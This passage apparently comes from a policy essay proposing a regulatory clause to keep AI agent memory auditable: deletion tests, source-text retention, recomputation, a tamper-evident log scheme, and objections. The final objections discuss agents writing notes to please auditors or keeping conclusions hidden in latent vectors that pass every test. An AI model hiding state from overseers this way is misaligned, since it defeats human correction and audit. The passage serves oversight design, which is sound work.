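$$\text{FRS}_{\text{worst}}=\max_t\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{share of codes recovered from tier } t \text{ after deletion}\right]$$

The table gives the results for memories stored as key facts, from 50 test conversations.

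| What the researchers deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The original record only | 21% | 22% |
| The original and the copy in the summary | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original made no measurable difference, because the agent answered from its summary. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, removing it, or replacing the code in it with a marker each brought the score to zero. But with only 50 independent cases, a true failure rate of up to about 6% could produce a zero.

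Real personal details are harder to delete than random codes. The test counted a code as recovered only if the agent repeated it exactly, but an agent could reveal an employee's illness in many different words. The researchers also did not test what remains in embeddings or caches, and they list both as future work. The 20% figure therefore doesn't measure what remains in the payroll agent's fifty vectors, but it shows that erasing the source text isn't enough, even when every copy is readable and easy to search.

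A company that uses opaque memory could comply with a deletion duty if it could trace the memory's vectors to their source text and recompute them without the deleted data. Without that text, its only safe option would be to delete all the vectors.

Deleting an entry would also break the chain of fingerprints in a tamper-evident log. The company can avoid this by giving each entry *eᵢ* a random number *sᵢ* and adding only their combined fingerprint to the chain:

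$$h_i=H\left(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,H(s_i\,\Vert\,e_i)\right)$$

To erase the entry, the company deletes *eᵢ* and *sᵢ* but keeps the inner fingerprint, so an auditor can still check the rest of the log. The random number prevents anyone from checking a guessed salary against the fingerprint.

### A model clause

The clause below includes the source-text rule, bans building vectors from other vectors, and requires anything people need to correct to be stored as text. It could go into a purchasing contract, an industry standard or a regulation. The "operator" is whoever runs the agent's memory, and may not be the company that made the model.

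1. *Scope.* This clause covers any stored state that can influence an agent in a later session, and any state that one agent passes to another, whatever its name or format. It covers the model's weights only if they change while the agent is working.
2. *Text that people control.* The operator must store standing instructions, permissions and corrections as text that authorised people can edit. The agent must receive the current version in every session.
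3. *Source text.* For any state that people cannot read, the operator must keep all the text that went into it, a record of each later deletion from the agent's context, and the versions of the software that produced it. The agent must not be able to alter these records.
4. *Recomputation.* The operator must be able to recompute unreadable state from this text by running each model or compressor over it once, without loading any earlier unreadable state.
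5. *Exception for caches.* Paragraphs 3 and 4 do not apply to a cache that the operator can discard at any time and rebuild from text the agent can currently see. This exception does not cover a design in which one layer can read what a later layer stored.
6. *Retention.* The operator must keep the source text while the agent uses the state and for six months afterwards, or for five years after a serious incident. People who keep an agent's memory only on their own device may delete it at any time.
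7. *Deletion.* If someone has a legal right to erasure, the operator must remove the data from the source text, summaries, indexes, caches and vectors within 30 days, and recompute anything that depended on it. This duty overrides paragraph 6 unless another law requires the operator to keep the data.
8. *Tests.* Before release and after every change of model or compressor, the operator must test whether the agent can restart from its text, whether editing a memory changes its behaviour, and whether a random sample of its notes matches the log.
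9. *Reporting.* The operator must tell customers and the regulator which formats its agents store and exchange, and must announce any new unreadable format before release. It must give them the test results. A provider that encrypts stored state must disclose its format and decrypt it for auditors.
10. *Other methods.* The regulator may approve a different arrangement that does at least as well on the same tests, and must review this clause every two years.

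The six-month period matches the AI Act's minimum for logs, and the five-year period matches the code of practice. Companies that provide or use high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act*, so many operators will need a way to store them anyway.

Paragraph 4 rules out some useful designs. NextMem, for example, computes each vector from the one before, so it would need approval under paragraph 10. Its short chain and relatively easy-to-decode vectors would be good reasons to approve it.

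The tests are fairly cheap. If the payroll company runs the restart test on 400 jobs of 50 steps each, using three copies of the agent, the test takes 60,000 steps and costs about $1,800 at three cents a step. The clause doesn't set a pass mark because nobody yet knows what size of gap between the full-state and text-only copies is normal. A regulator could collect results for a year or two and then set one.

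### A coding agent with prefix caching

The payroll agent already keeps its memory as text, and its prefix cache falls under the exception in paragraph 5. The company only needs to save the full transcript before each compaction and stop the agent from editing that copy.

If the agent produces two million tokens of transcript a week, the archive grows by about 8 MB. A thousand such agents would need about 416 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Protecting the archive and handling deletion requests would probably cost much more than storing it.

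The exception would end if the company used KV-streams or OpenAI's encrypted compaction item. With KV-streams, whose cache can hold information from deleted text, the company would need to keep the full transcript and the deletion record. With the compaction item, it would need OpenAI to disclose the format and agree to decrypt the item for an auditor. Without that agreement, the company couldn't show that it complied.

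### A team of agents exchanging caches

Suppose one agent reads a set of payment logs and passes its KV cache, but not the logs, to a second agent. The exception doesn't apply, because the second agent can't see the text the cache was computed from. The handoff is still legal if the operator keeps the logs and records which agent received which part of them. An auditor could then discover that the second agent had received salary data it shouldn't have had.

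If the second agent adds its own text and passes everything to a third, the operator can still recompute the final cache by running the model once over all the text, as long as the archive has every piece in the right order. Cache-to-Cache could also comply, because its translator works from a cache that the first model computed from a readable question.

LatentMAS would not comply, because no single pass over the text could recreate its planner's latent steps. Replacing those steps with written reasoning would make it comply, but it would lose much of its speed advantage. The clause is therefore a heavy burden for teams that need very fast collaboration. A regulator might reasonably allow latent steps for a short task in an isolated system if the operator destroys them afterwards, but it should not allow them for agents with internet access.

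### A phone assistant with compressed memory

A phone assistant might compress its owner's messages and appointments into vectors so that a small model can use them quickly. At 5,000 tokens a day, a year's source text takes up about 7 MB, so the phone can easily store it, and the text need not leave the device.

How the assistant organises its vectors matters much more. If it updates a single set every night from the previous night's set, it breaks paragraph 4, and a deleted message could keep influencing every later version. If it makes a separate set for each day, directly from that day's text, it can delete a message and recompute only that day's set. Recomputing one set with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 30 trillion operations, not counting attention. A phone that sustained 5 trillion operations a second would need six seconds for one day's set and about 37 minutes to rebuild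 the whole year after a model upgrade, which it could do overnight while charging.

The retention rule would be intrusive here without the exception in paragraph 6. People shouldn't have to keep their private messages for six months to help a future investigator. The exception ends if the phone's maker copies the memory to its own servers, because the maker is then an operator with the power to read, lose or misuse it. The maker also shouldn't run the tests on customers' data, since it can use test phones with invented owners.

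### Objections to the clause

The clause favours designs that start from text. Critics could say this freezes today's technology, since future agents may remember things in ways that don't fit text at all. However, paragraph 3 allows any format that has source text behind it, and paragraph 10 lets a developer show that something else works as well. The EU's code similarly recognises that companies may find more efficient ways to reach equal or better safety. The regulator should keep the details of the tests in a separate document, because it may need to correct them as quickly as OpenAI corrected its monitorability score. One remaining drawback is that a memory with no written source would have to wait for approval even if it was safe.

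A second worry is that honest companies will pay for compliance while others quietly use vectors. This is a serious problem for a voluntary standard. A law can cover every product sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, but it still has to catch those who break it. In the earlier example of two competing developers, Alpha would gain $15 million a year by secretly switching to vectors, and would lose $25 million if customers found out. With a fine *F* and a probability *d* of discovery, the switch stops paying when

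$$d\,(25+F)>15$$

If the chance of discovery is 40%, a fine of just over $12.5 million is enough to deter a violation. At 10%, the fine has to exceed $125 million, more than Alpha's annual profit. Inspections and protection for whistleblowers may therefore deter violations better than very large fines. Neither would catch someone who downloads an open-weight model and adds a latent memory at home, but customers such as banks and hospitals could refuse to buy agents from suppliers that don't accept the clause.

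The third objection is that companies will keep neat, reassuring text that has little to do with what their agents use. A rule that asked only for readable notes would encourage this, particularly if developers trained agents to write notes that auditors liked. The clause therefore relies on the source text, which the harness records and the agent can't rewrite. The restart and editing tests check whether the agent depends on readable memory. The norm against training chains of thought to look nice should also apply to notes. Developers can reward notes for being accurate and useful to the next session, but not for pleasing auditors. An agent could still pass every test and keep a conclusion in its vectors that appears nowhere in the text, so operators shouldn't give an agent with latent memory more freedom just because it complies with the clause.
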